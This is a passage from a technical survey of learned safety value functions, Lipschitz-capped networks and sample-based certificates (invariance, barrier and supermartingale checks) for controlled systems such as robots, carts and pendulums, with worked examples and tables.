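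*Safe Value Functions* (2021) describes the reachability value V as the closest distance between the trajectory and the failure set. This is different from the current state's distance to the boundary of the safe set, beyond which failure is unavoidable, even when the constraint margin l is a signed distance to the failure set, as it often is.

In the robot and wall example, a robot at rest 5 m from the wall has V = 5, because it never needs to move closer. The nearest boundary point, just before the doomed states, is 3 m from the wall at an approach speed of 3.46 m/s. If a metre and a metre per second count equally, that point is √(2² + 3.46²) = 4 away. V overstates this distance because its slope exceeds 1 in some directions. Dividing V by its true Lipschitz constant of 2.24 gives a valid radius, also 2.24, little more than half the distance. Similarly, the safe positions for the vehicle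 in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) shrink inwards from the edge of the track as the vehicle goes faster.

The dynamics can also make V flat. Suppose a cart rolls towards a wall at 1 m/s and can't stop, but can move sideways at up to 1 m/s to pass through a gap 0.6 m wide. Two carts with the same steering stay the same distance apart, so V has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If the cart starts 10 m away in line with the gap, its best path is through the middle, with 0.3 m to spare on each side. V is therefore 0.3 there, even though the nearest position from which the cart can't avoid hitting the wall is 7.3 m away.

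Discounting can shrink the value much further. In the one-dimensional example of Li and colleagues, the reach-avoid set runs from −2 to 0.5, so a state at x = 0.4 is 0.1 from the boundary. The discounted value V_γ at that state is about 0.024 with γ = 0.99 and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ with γ = 0.9. The guaranteed Lipschitz constant of V_γ is 1 in both cases.

| State | True value | Lipschitz constant | Certified radius | Distance to boundary |
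|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at rest, 5 m from the wall | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4 |
| Cart, 10 m from the gap | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 7.3 |
| x = 0.4, γ = 0.99 | 0.024 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.1 |
| x = 0.4, γ = 0.9 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.1 |

These are the radii for a network that has learned the value function perfectly, so the low ones come from the function itself and a better architecture can't raise them.

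### Which function should the network learn?

A network could instead learn the signed distance to the boundary of the true safe set. This distance has the same sign as the undiscounted V and would certify the full distance in the table's last column. Its sign is also less sensitive to learning errors. If the output is off by at most 0.01 everywhere, the learned zero level set lies within 0.01 of the true boundary. With V_γ at γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 could reverse the sign at x = 0.4 and at many states further inside the set.

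Bellman training won't find the signed distance, because the signed distance does not solve the Bellman equation. The robot at rest 5 m from the wall has a signed distance of 4. In a time step of 0.1 s it can accelerate away to 0.2 m/s, where the signed distance is about 4.18. The right-hand side of the undiscounted equation is then min{5, 4.18} = 4.18, so an update would change the value from 4 to 4.18. The signed distance also can't solve the discounted equation of Li and colleagues unless it equals V_γ, the only bounded solution.

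Training with the hKR loss requires no Bellman equation, but it does require labels. A physical object's geometry provides them, whereas labelling a safe set means solving the reachability problem itself. If a simulated robot comes to rest away from the wall without failing, its starting state is safe in that model. If it crashes, the starting state is not necessarily unsafe, because a better policy might have prevented the crash. Labelling such states unsafe is therefore conservative.

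*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on yes-or-no labels for a different reason, namely that discounted values can shrink as the horizon grows. It works through a nested sequence of sets of states from which the system can stay safe for increasingly long horizons. The hKR loss also requires labels of this kind.

Another option is to learn V first and convert it to a distance afterwards. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) explains that a function loses its unit slope as its boundary moves, and that classical methods restore it by periodically recomputing the distance to the current boundary. An engineer could similarly train a critic with the Bellman equation and then fit a 1-Lipschitz network to its signs. The second network would reproduce the critic's mistakes and might add its own near the boundary, so the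 engineer would have to prove separately that its positive set is safe.

The conversion also loses a useful property of V. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) notes that every level set of the undiscounted value inside the safe set encloses a safe invariant set. If V is at least 0.25 now, the best policy can keep it at or above 0.25 forever. The cart's value stays at 0.3 all the way to the gap, but its signed distance falls from 7.3 to at most 0.3 however it steers. A safety filter that requires an output of at least 1 would therefore find no acceptable action as the cart nears the gap, even though the cart is safe. The larger radii save samples only in open space, because both functions certify a radius of at most 0.3 in the gap.

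## What does a Lipschitz cap cost in expressive power?

A network with a capped slope can describe any safe set, however intricate, but it can't always reproduce the true value function on that set, because the value may change faster than the cap allows. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) make this distinction in *Pay attention to your loss*, disputing the common belief that capped networks are weaker. They accept that the cap limits what a network can express in regression, where the size of the output matters, but argue that it doesn't in classification, where only the winning class counts. Both cases apply to a safety critic, because its sign defines the claimed safe set and training fits the size of its output.

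### Shapes and corners

Every closed set S is the non-negative set of some 1-Lipschitz function. One example is minus the distance from x to S, which is 0 on S, negative everywhere else, and never has slope above 1. The signed distance also works, and it is positive in the interior of S. For classifiers, Béthune and colleagues prove that if the inputs of each class form a closed set, some function with slope 1 almost everywhere has the right sign at all of them.

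Their other argument is the rescaling described earlier, which works for any trained network, even if nobody knows its Lipschitz constant.

In their experiments, a 1-Lipschitz network learned the signed distance to the fourth stage of a Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal curve, from an image of 160,000 pixels. Another memorised randomly assigned labels for the CIFAR-100 images with 99.96 percent accuracy, which requires a very irregular decision boundary.

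A Lipschitz cap doesn't limit which safe sets the sign of the value function can represent, but it does limit how far the value can be from zero. In a safe corridor 0.2 wide, no point is more than 0.1 from the edge, where the value is zero, so no network that meets the cap can output more than 0.1 times the cap there.

Corners in the safety value don't require a larger Lipschitz constant either. They arise because the value is a minimum of margins, and taking a minimum never raises the constant. MaxMin activations can reproduce these corners exactly, while smooth activations such as tanh round them off.

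### A jump becomes a ramp

Suppose the true value drops by J at some point. The network's output is continuous, so at that point it is at least J/2 away from the true value on one side of the drop, and no Lipschitz cap can bring the worst error below J/2. The cap L sets the minimum width of the transition, because the output needs a distance of at least J/L to fall by J.

In the one-dimensional example of Li and colleagues, the undiscounted value drops from about 0.5 to −1.5 at x = 0.5, so the jump J is 2. With a Lipschitz cap of 2.5, the worst error is at least 1 and the ramp is at least 0.8 wide, in a reach-avoid set that is only 2.5 wide. The effect on the value's sign depends on where the ramp lies.

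| Position of the ramp | Output at x = 0.5 | Output changes sign at | Worst error | Effect on the claimed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at the jump | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2 | Includes failing states from 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Crosses zero at the jump | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Correct |
| Smallest worst error | −0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | Loses good states from 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Ends at the jump | −1.5 | −0.1 | 2 | Loses good states from −0.1 to 0.5 |

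A capped network can therefore get every sign right here, but not while also minimising the error. Minimising the worst-case error makes the output at the jump −0.5, halfway between the two levels, which moves the sign change into the good states. This is harmless only because the value is further below zero after the jump than it was above zero before it. If the levels were 1.5 and −0.5, the output at the jump would be +0.5, and failing states up to 0.2 beyond the jump would be classified as safe. Minimising squared error also centres the ramp on the jump if both levels are flat and the samples are equally dense on both sides.

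Clipping the margins is an easy remedy. If the designer clips both margins at ±0.5 before training, the undiscounted value is also clipped at ±0.5, because minima and maxima commute with clipping. The jump then runs from 0.5 to −0.5 and its midpoint is 0, so the function with the smallest worst-case error changes sign exactly at the jump. However, a clipped value never exceeds 0.5, so the ball argument works only if L·ρ is below 0.5.

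Values that are steep but continuous follow the same logic. If the error is at most ε everywhere, then V(x) − V(y) is at most 2ε + L·‖x − y‖ for any two states. The worst error is therefore at least half the largest value of

V(x) − V(y) − L·‖x − y‖,

and some L-Lipschitz function achieves exactly this. For the robot in front of the wall, whose value has a steepest slope of 2.24, a cap of 1 forces an error of about 1.7 m somewhere in the 10 m by 4 m/s region. Multiplying the margin by 0.4 before training removes the problem, since the value then has a slope of at most 0.9 and the same sign. A jump survives any such rescaling. Shrinking it narrows the ramp just as a higher cap would, and it increases the number of samples in the same way.

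### Can real architectures reach everything under the cap?

The arguments so far concern functions. Whether networks can approximate all the functions that the cap permits is a separate matter.

*Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (Eckstein, 2020) shows that, on a bounded set and under mild conditions on the activation, L-Lipschitz networks with one hidden layer can approximate any L-Lipschitz function arbitrarily well. The cap therefore excludes only functions that are too steep to be L-Lipschitz. But Eckstein describes this class of networks as an idealisation, and no practical construction produces exactly the networks whose true constant is at most L.

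*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* proves that a class of networks with MaxMin activations can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. In these networks, each row of the first weight matrix has length at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of every later matrix sum to at most 1. The proof requires the class to have two properties. First, for any two inputs and any two target values that differ by no more than the distance between the inputs, some network in the class must output the target value at each input. A single linear layer can do this. Second, the class must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its networks. The proof constructs these by running the two networks side by side and sorting their outputs.

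Running networks side by side can violate the spectral-norm constraint that most designers use, even if each network satisfies it. If the first layer of each of two networks passes on the same input x, the stacked layer is (1, 1)ᵀ, whose spectral norm of 1.41 exceeds the cap of 1. Anil and colleagues therefore left open whether MaxMin networks with capped spectral norms can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, though in practice they found none that these networks couldn't approximate.

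Ordinary ReLU networks with capped spectral norms can't represent |x| with slope 1, and the two-unit network described earlier reaches only half that slope. Doubling the cap would let it represent |x|, but would also double the threshold L_V·ρ, so a grid in four state variables would need 16 times as many samples to restore the original threshold.

ReLU works better in residual layers, as Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) prove in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*. Their networks use a slightly more general form of the convex potential layer, which can fold space along a plane. Folding along the line where two numbers are equal replaces them with their maximum and minimum, as MaxMin does. If width and depth can grow without limit, these networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. They can also represent every piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function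 exactly.

The theorem doesn't constrain the weights of the first layer, which expands the state to the network's width. It keeps only the resulting networks that are 1-Lipschitz. Existing implementations limit this layer to norm 1, and Murari and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't cover that choice. They suggest leaving the layer unconstrained and penalising steep gradients. This is reasonable for many uses, but it doesn't guarantee the Lipschitz bound that a certificate needs.

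Their second theorem avoids this. It inserts extra linear maps between the residual layers, with explicit limits on every weight, and the network needs a width of only d + 3 for d inputs, or 15 for a robot with 12 state variables. In each layer, d units carry a copy of the input, two compare numbers, and one stores an intermediate result. The network processes the linear pieces one at a time, so the maximum of n linear functions takes n − 1 residual layers. A designer who followed the proof literally would need about a thousand layers for a value function with a thousand pieces.

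None of these theorems bounds the network size needed for a given accuracy. A counting argument gives a lower limit for any architecture, capped or not. A unit cube in 12 dimensions contains 5¹², or about 244 million, small cubes of side 0.2. Placing a pyramid of height 0.1 in each, pointing either up or down, gives a different 1-Lipschitz function for every combination of directions. No network can approximate two of these functions with a worst error below 0.1, so each function needs a different network. Some of these networks therefore need at least 244 million bits, or 7.6 million weights of 32 bits each. Halving the error raises this to 31 billion weights. Real value functions are far more regular, but that regularity has to come from the dynamics because the cap alone doesn't guarantee it.

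Depth also matters for finite networks. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks that sort a whole layer at once could approximate some simple functions with two layers, while networks that sort in pairs needed several. When Anil and colleagues raised the number of inputs from 128 to 512 in their cone experiments, the score of seven-layer MaxMin networks fell from 95 to 88 percent of the optimum, and the score of ReLU networks fell to 49 percent.

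The same researchers tested how close networks come to their Lipschitz cap on an ordinary task, classifying digits, using orthogonal weights and a cap of 10. On the training images, the MaxMin network's steepest slopes came close to 10, while the ReLU network's stayed nearer to 8. As they tightened the cap, more units in the ReLU networks stayed on, which preserved slope. In the worst case, about a tenth of the units were always on, which made them linear, so they added no bends to the function.

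### The choice of layer in control

Wei and colleagues compared three kinds of layer on control problems. Their networks learn a Lyapunov function, which falls along every trajectory outside a small ball around the equilibrium. The system therefore can't leave a region where the function is below a certain level. A branch-and-bound program then verifies that region. The table gives the verified share of the state space, averaged over runs, with a standard linear controller (LQR) for comparison.

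| Method | Pendulum, 2 state variables | Cartpole, 4 state variables |
|---|---|---|
| LQR | 23.3% | 0.19% |
| Spectral normalization | 59.5% | 5.34% |
| Orthogonal layers | 61.3% | 5.30% |
| Sandwich layers | 73.8% | 5.40% |

On the pendulum, sandwich layers verified a region about a fifth larger than the other two layer types did. On the cartpole, a cart balancing a pole, the choice of layer made almost no difference, and going from two to four sandwich layers raised the verified share of the state space only from 5.36 to 5.43 percent. Something other than expressive power probably sets the limit there, since the region has to fit inside the box of states that the researchers chose, and in four dimensions even the largest ball inside a cube fills only 31 percent of it.

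The comparison is also a little unfair to orthogonal layers. The verification program requires a Lyapunov function with three continuous derivatives, so the researchers used tanh, which shrinks gradients, instead of MaxMin. They did not test orthogonal weights with MaxMin, the combination Anil and colleagues recommend.

These are Lyapunov functions rather than safety critics. A Lyapunov function has to satisfy inequalities, and any positive multiple of a valid one is also valid, so training can settle on a flat one that meets the cap. Wei and colleagues varied the cap from 1 to 4 on both systems and verified the result in all four runs each time. They advise against much smaller caps, because the function becomes so flat that vanishing gradients hinder training. A safety critic, however, has to satisfy an equation, so its slope is fixed once the designer chooses the margin and the discount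 factor.

Policies can't be rescaled, because halving the torque changes the action. Wei and colleagues therefore gave their controllers much higher caps, 38 for the pendulum and 84 for the cartpole, to match or slightly exceed the gain of the linear controller.

### Training on targets that are too steep

Reinforcement learning fits the critic to targets computed from the critic itself, and these targets can be steeper than the critic's Lipschitz cap K allows. When L_f is at least 1, the earlier calculation for the standard discount shows that every target stays within the cap if γL_f is below 1 and K is at least L_l(1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f), the bound on the slope of the exact solution. With a smaller K, the critic may have to flatten its targets in every round, and the resulting errors carry over into the next round's targets.

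The drifting system x⁺ = 1.02x, with margin 1 − |x| and γ = 0.95, shows how much damage this can do. The exact discounted solution has a slope of 1.61 and is positive for |x| below about 0.62. Now cap the slope at 1 and fit each round by least squares on the interval from −1 to 1. If the current function is a − |x|, the target is

0.05 + 0.95a − 1.019|x|.

The best capped fit has slope 1 and a new peak of 0.0405 + 0.95a. Repeating this leads to a = 0.81, so the final function is positive for all |x| below 0.81. The cap enlarges the false safe set that discounting already created. Most engineers would still think the fit had succeeded, because the mean squared error in the last round is only about 0.00003.

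Raising the cap to 1.61 or multiplying the margin by 0.62 removes this extra error. If γL_f is 1 or more, the formula gives no cap that is sure to be high enough, though a particular system may still have a moderate slope.

The direction of the error matters more than its size. If the capped function lies at or below its undiscounted Bellman target at every state, its positive set is safe by the same argument as for an exact solution. The usual squared-error loss penalises overshoots and undershoots equally, even though only overshoots threaten safety. A designer could weight overshoots more heavily, but would still have to check the result.

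### Capped critics in reinforcement learning

Critics with capped layers can be trained in practice. *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization* (2021) links exploding gradients to poor performance and normalises the weights so that deeper networks can learn. *Effects of Spectral Normalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same method to multi-agent critics. It compares the critic to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, because each provides the gradients that train a second network. Both papers use the cap to stabilise learning rather than to certify safety.

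*Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer. It combines reinforcement learning for traffic signals with a spectrally normalised Lyapunov network, and uses the Lipschitz bound to limit the effect of errors in a learned traffic model. Its guarantee concerns the expected long-run constraint violation, so it doesn't certify a region of states. The product of the spectral norms also bounds only the slope of the network. The Lyapunov function is the squared length of the network's output plus a quadratic term, and squaring makes the slope grow with the output, so bounding the function's slope requires bounded states as well.

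No published safety critic appears to combine hard-capped layers, training by reinforcement learning and a certificate based on the cap. Wei and colleagues use capped layers and derive a certificate from the cap, but they train directly on the Lyapunov conditions with known dynamics. Li and colleagues train their critic by reinforcement learning. Their certificates rely on the dynamics, using either a Lipschitz constant or second-order cone programming, so they don't need a bound on the critic's slope.

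## What has to be checked at each sample to prove a set safe?

A certificate based on the cap starts with two frozen networks, a value network V and a policy π. Let S be the set of states where V(x) ≥ 0. The constraint condition requires l(x) ≥ 0 for every x in S, so S contains no failure states. The invariance condition requires V(f(x, π(x))) ≥ 0 for every x in S, so π keeps the next state in S. If both hold, a system that starts in S and follows π stays in S forever and never fails.

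Neither condition involves the Bellman equation, so the proof is valid whenever both hold, even if V comes from a critic that never converged or one with a heavy discount. The constant network V = 1 fails the constraint condition. A network that outputs the robot's distance from the wall meets the constraint condition but fails the invariance condition.

Derajić's design meets the constraint condition automatically because V never exceeds l. Any other network will too if the designer replaces V with min{V, l} before running the other checks. Otherwise, the condition can be checked at the samples. If V(x_i) < −L_V·ρ, the ball of radius ρ around x_i contains no state of S. If l(x_i) ≥ L_l·ρ, where L_l is the Lipschitz constant of the margin l, the ball contains no failure. If every sample in a cover passes at least one of these tests, the constraint condition holds throughout the region.

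S must also lie entirely inside the region that the samples cover. In discrete time, one step can jump across a ring of states with negative V, so having such a ring around the region is not enough. One simple remedy is to replace V with the minimum of V and the signed distance to the region's edge, which makes V negative everywhere outside the region. This doesn't raise the Lipschitz constant if L_V is at least 1.

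### From one next state to a ball of next states

Write F(x) = f(x, π(x)) for the closed-loop map, and L_cl for its Lipschitz constant. If x lies within ρ of the sample x_i, their next states lie within L_cl·ρ of each other. Therefore

V(F(x)) ≥ V(F(x_i)) − L_V·‖F(x) − F(x_i)‖ ≥ V(F(x_i)) − L_V·L_cl·ρ.

The invariance condition holds on the whole ball if

V(f(x_i, π(x_i))) ≥ L_V·L_cl·ρ.

The left-hand side is the slack at x_i. A program computes it by evaluating the policy, simulating one step and evaluating V at the result. It can skip samples with V(x_i) < −L_V·ρ, because their balls don't touch S. Samples just outside S still have to pass the check, because their balls may contain states in S.

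L_V comes from the construction of the value network, but L_cl depends on both the policy and the dynamics. Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, assume that the dynamics have one constant in the state and another in the action, here L_f and L_fu. For any two states x and y, the triangle inequality separates the effect of changing the state from the effect of changing the action:

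‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ ‖f(x, π(x)) − f(y, π(x))‖ + ‖f(y, π(x)) − f(y, π(y))‖ ≤ (L_f + L_fu·L_π)·‖x − y‖.

So L_cl is at most L_f + L_fu·L_π, and a capped policy network supplies L_π.

### A worked example

Take a system with one state variable,

x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u, with |u| ≤ 1,

which fails if |x| exceeds 2. Without control, the state grows by 10 percent per step. The value function is V = 0.8 − |x|, so S is the interval from −0.8 to 0.8, and the policy is π(x) = −1.25x, which stays within the control limits on S. The margin is l = 2 − |x|. Since V is always 1.2 below l, the constraint condition needs no samples.

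Under this policy, the next state is 1.1x − 0.125x = 0.975x, and the slack is 0.8 − 0.975|x|. The slack is smallest at the two ends of S, where |x| falls from 0.8 to 0.78, leaving 0.02. No policy can do better there, because the control is already at its limit. If S grew towards |x| = 1, where full control can only hold the state in place, the smallest slack would shrink to 0.

The constants are L_V = 1, L_f = 1.1, L_fu = 0.1 and L_π = 1.25, so the composed closed-loop constant is 1.1 + 0.1 × 1.25 = 1.225. The simplest proof uses the smallest slack, 0.02, for every sample. It requires 0.02 ≥ 1.225ρ, so ρ can be at most about 0.0163. Each sample covers a length of 2ρ and S has length 1.6, so the proof takes 49 samples. With the true closed-loop constant, 0.975, it takes 39.

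| Bound on how far the next states can separate | Constant | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| One constant for state and action together, L_f·(1 + L_π) | 2.475 | 99 |
| Separate constants, L_f + L_fu·L_π | 1.225 | 49 |
| Same action throughout each ball, L_f | 1.1 | 44 |
| True closed-loop constant | 0.975 | 39 |

Most samples have far more slack than 0.02. At x = 0 the slack is 0.8, which is enough for a ball of radius 0.64 even with the composed constant. At x = ±0.72 the slack is 0.098, which is enough for a radius of 0.08. These three balls cover S exactly, so three well-placed samples prove the same result as 49 equally spaced ones under the simpler accounting.

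### What composition leaves out

The composed constant is too large because it ignores signs. The dynamics contribute a slope of 1.1 and the policy contributes −0.125. The closed loop's slope is their sum, but the triangle inequality adds their absolute values. This error is especially harmful in control because a stabilising policy works by opposing the dynamics. In a region small enough for a gain of 5 to respect the control limit, raising the gain from 1.25 to 5 would lower the true constant from 0.975 to 0.6 but raise the composed one from 1.225 to 1.6.

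The same effect occurs with the robot in front of the wall. Suppose the robot updates its acceleration every 0.1 s to −10 times its velocity, limited to 2 m/s² in either direction. Then L_f is about 1.051, L_fu is about 0.1 and L_π is 10, so composition bounds the closed-loop Lipschitz constant by about 2.05. The true constant is 1.051. With two state variables, the looser bound requires almost four times as many samples for the same slack.

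If the dynamics have a known formula, an engineer can preserve the cancellation by bounding the closed-loop derivative as a whole,

∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u · ∂π/∂x,

over each ball. With a black-box simulator this isn't possible. The engineer then has to compose separate constants or estimate L_cl from samples, and such an estimate is not a proven upper bound.

### Why fix the policy?

Control invariance requires only that some admissible action keeps the next state in S. A program could therefore ignore π and search at each sample for an action u_i that makes V(f(x_i, u_i)) large. The same action then works throughout the ball if

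V(f(x_i, u_i)) ≥ L_V·L_f·ρ.

This test doesn't contain L_π, and in the example it reduces the count from 49 to 44.

But searching for an action is harder than evaluating a policy. As a function of the action, V(f(x_i, u)) can have many local maxima, so an optimiser can miss a suitable action even when one exists. With a worst-case disturbance, the program would also have to solve a minimisation for every action it considers. The resulting proof applies to a controller that looks up the action stored for a nearby sample, and doesn't cover a robot that runs π instead. Checking a fixed policy takes only one simulated step per sample and certifies the controller that the robot will use. However, this check can fail because the policy is poor, even if S is control-invariant.

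Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, avoid the search over actions in another way. They record an expert controller and check the safety condition at each sampled state using only the expert's action. They acknowledge that this may be conservative, since another action might satisfy the condition by a wider margin.

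### Disturbances and measurement errors

With a disturbance d, the next state is f(x, u, d). Suppose that ‖d‖ never exceeds a bound D, and that the dynamics have constant L_fd in the disturbance. The worst disturbance moves the next state by at most L_fd·D from where it would be with d = 0, so the test becomes

V(f(x_i, π(x_i), 0)) ≥ L_V·(L_cl·ρ + L_fd·D),

where L_cl has to hold for every permitted disturbance. A finer cover reduces the first term on the right but not the second. If the example becomes x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1(u + d) with |d| ≤ 0.1, the disturbance uses up half of the smallest slack, and the count rises from 49 to 98. With |d| ≤ 0.2 it uses up all of it, and no number of samples is enough.

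The bound D covers anything the model leaves out. In the drone race of Li and colleagues, d is the unpredictable part of the other drone's acceleration, limited to 0.1 m/s², while the controlled drone can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² along each axis. Li and colleagues suggest estimating the bound from earlier data or a physical model. If the estimate is too low, the certificate does not cover the real system.

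Instead of adding the disturbance term, a program can compute the lowest value of V over all permitted disturbances at each sample and compare it with L_V·L_cl·ρ. This is never more conservative, and it helps when the disturbance mostly pushes in directions where V is flat. But the program needs a proven lower bound on that minimum, because trying a few disturbances could miss the worst one.

The test needs another term to account for sensor errors. If the policy receives a state that is off by up to e, its action changes by at most L_π·e and the next state by at most L_fu·L_π·e. The right-hand side of the test therefore grows by L_V·L_fu·L_π·e. In the example, an error of 0.01 reduces the slack by only 0.00125. Al Makdah and colleagues cap L_π to limit the effect of such errors. In their experiments, policies that were more robust to measurement errors performed worse when there were none.

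### What happens between steps?

A discrete-time proof covers only the moments when the controller acts, but a robot also moves between them. At 4 m/s it travels 0.4 m in 0.1 s, far enough to pass through a thin obstacle while both sampled positions are clear.

Let M be the highest speed at which the state can move and Δt the time step. At any moment the state is at most M·Δt/2 away from its position at the previous or the next step. Strengthening the constraint condition to

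l(x) ≥ L_l·M·Δt/2 for every x in S

therefore rules out failures between steps. For the robot this means keeping 0.2 m from the wall. V may become negative between steps without harm, because the proof needs the system to be in S only when the policy chooses its next action. The function f must also describe the motion over a whole step accurately, or the engineer must include the integration error in D.

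The alternative is to prove invariance in continuous time. With dynamics ẋ = f(x,u), the condition concerns the rate at which V changes along the motion:

∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) + α(V(x)) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. V may fall, but only at a rate that vanishes as V approaches 0. A function for which some admissible action always satisfies this inequality is a control barrier function.

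Extending this condition from samples to balls requires a Lipschitz constant for ∇V as well as V. The gradient of a network with ReLU or MaxMin activations has no such constant, because it jumps at the boundaries between linear pieces. Lindemann and colleagues therefore require a twice differentiable function. In 2021, they knew of no general way except sampling to bound the Lipschitz constant of a neural network's gradient. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* has since addressed this problem. The discrete-time test needs only L_V, so it also works for gradient-norm-preserving networks, which make the best use of their Lipschitz cap.

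If V is a simple known function and only the dynamics f are unknown, sampling is easier. For x within ρ of a sample x_i, ∇V(x)·f(x) differs from ∇V(x)·f(x_i) by at most ‖∇V(x)‖·L_f·ρ. Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, use Lipschitz bounds on V's rate of change to prove stability region by region. They add samples only where the proof fails, and needed a few thousand for systems with two or three state variables. An earlier method needed 9 million evenly spaced samples for an oscillator with two state variables.

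### Barrier functions learned from samples

In *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Mulagaleti and Del Prete derive a condition that contains the invariance test as a special case. With the sign converted, their barrier property is

V(F(x)) ≥ (1 − ᾱ)·V(x) for every x in S,

where ᾱ is between 0 and 1. At ᾱ = 1 this is the invariance condition. Smaller values also limit how fast V can fall. If the property holds outside S too, with ᾱ above 0, it draws the system back towards S.

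Training enforces a stricter version at the samples, V(F(x_i)) ≥ (1 − α)·V(x_i) + δ, with α no larger than ᾱ. In a part of S where V is at least c, the property then extends to all states if

ρ ≤ (δ + (ᾱ − α)·c) / (L_V·L_cl + (1 − ᾱ)·L_V).

The worked example fits this form exactly, with α = 0.025 and δ = 0.02, because V(F(x)) = 0.975·V(x) + 0.02. With ᾱ = 1 and c = 0, the formula gives the radius of 0.0163 found earlier. In the inner half of S, where V is at least 0.4, it allows a radius of about 0.33, roughly 20 times larger.

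Proving the barrier property at the original rate, ᾱ = 0.025, takes 88 samples, and they must be equally dense everywhere. V now appears on both sides of the inequality, so the proof has to allow for changes in V at both the current state and the next one. Proving this stronger property is a poor use of samples for an engineer who only wants to know that S is safe.

Lindemann and colleagues apply the ball argument to three requirements. Their function must be at least γ_safe at safe samples, be at most −γ_unsafe at samples in a layer around the data, and satisfy the continuous-time condition with margin γ_dyn at each recorded state. Each requirement extends to the states between samples if the sample spacing is no larger than the margin divided by the relevant Lipschitz constant, after allowances for time variation and measurement error. A function with Lipschitz constant L needs a distance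 of at least (γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/L to fall from γ_safe to −γ_unsafe. They drop the first requirement in a buffer of that width, so a smaller L widens the buffer and shrinks the safe set.

They tested the method on lane keeping in a driving simulator, with four state variables and γ_dyn = 0.01. Even if the Lipschitz constant of the continuous-time condition were 1, every state would need a sample within 0.01, and a regular grid that fine has 100 million points per unit cube. The theorem gives a guarantee only if the conditions hold exactly, but their algorithm accepts a function once it meets them "satisfactorily", and they acknowledge that meeting all of them may be impossible in practice.

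### Expected-decrease checks for random disturbances

A worst-case bound treats a rare gust of wind as if it blew at every step. If the disturbance is random with a known distribution, an engineer can instead prove that the system avoids failure with probability at least p. The certificate is a function W that is low at safe states, where V is high. Its values along a trajectory form a supermartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its current value.

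In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues train W as a neural network. W must be non-negative everywhere, at most 1 at the starting states and at least 1/(1 − p) at unsafe states. Outside the target, wherever W is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value must fall by at least some fixed ε > 0 per step. A non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 or below ever reaches λ with probability at most 1/λ. For p = 0.99, unsafe states have W ≥ 100, so the system reaches an unsafe state with probability at most 1 percent. The expected decrease also ensures that the system reaches the target unless W rises to 1/(1 − p) first. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) adds a condition that keeps the system in part of the target with high probability.

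Žikelić and colleagues check the expected decrease on a grid. If every state lies within τ of a grid point, measured as a sum of coordinate differences, each grid point x_i must satisfy

E[W(f(x_i, π(x_i), ω))] < W(x_i) − τ·K, with K = L_W·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1),

where ω is the random disturbance and L_f is a joint constant for state and action. The final +1 allows for the change in W at the current state. With L_W = 1 and the constants of the worked example, K would be 3.475, compared with 1.225 for the invariance test. The program bounds the expectation from above by dividing the disturbances into small cells and taking the highest possible W in each. The whole check is therefore deterministic, and p refers only to the randomness of the disturbance.

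Starting from policies trained for 100 rounds, they verified probabilities of up to 93.3 percent for a linear system, 92.1 percent for a pendulum and 90.4 percent for a collision-avoidance task, all with two state variables. Starting from policies trained for only 20 rounds, they failed to certify any of the three tasks with the policy frozen. When they trained the policy together with W, they succeeded on two, with 96.7 percent for the linear system and 80.9 percent for collision avoidance. If a check fails, it may therefore be worth retraining the policy before refining the grid.

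Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) explain why higher probabilities are hard to prove in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*. W has to rise from 1 to 1/(1 − p) between the starting states and the unsafe ones, so L_W is at least (1/(1 − p) − 1) divided by the distance between them. For p = 0.999999 and a distance of 1, that is almost a million. They train the logarithm of W instead, which only needs to rise from 0 to 13.8. The grid check still works because moving by τ changes the logarithm by at most τ·K, which multiplies W by at most e^(τK), and this factor can be moved outside the expectation. They also replace the +1 in K with interval bounds on the certificate in each grid cell, which are usually tighter.

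They also tighten the Lipschitz bound for the networks. They weight each hidden unit by its effect on the output, so that large weights leading into a unit with little effect raise the bound less. They combine this with the loop transformation's splitting of each ReLU. For a small network in their paper, the product of norms gives a bound of 10, either technique alone gives 6, and both together give 4, which is the true Lipschitz constant. The calculation takes 0.2 seconds, fast enough to repeat each time training changes the networks.

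On the pendulum, a baseline with neither improvement took 721 seconds to verify a probability of 80 percent and could not verify 90 percent within the 30-minute limit. With both improvements, the program verified 80 percent in 77 seconds and 99.9999 percent in 137 seconds. Logarithms alone also reached 99.9999 percent, in 218 seconds, while the tighter constants alone reached only 90 percent, so reducing the rise the certificate needs helped more than bounding its slope accurately. With four state variables, the full method verified 99.99 percent within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs.

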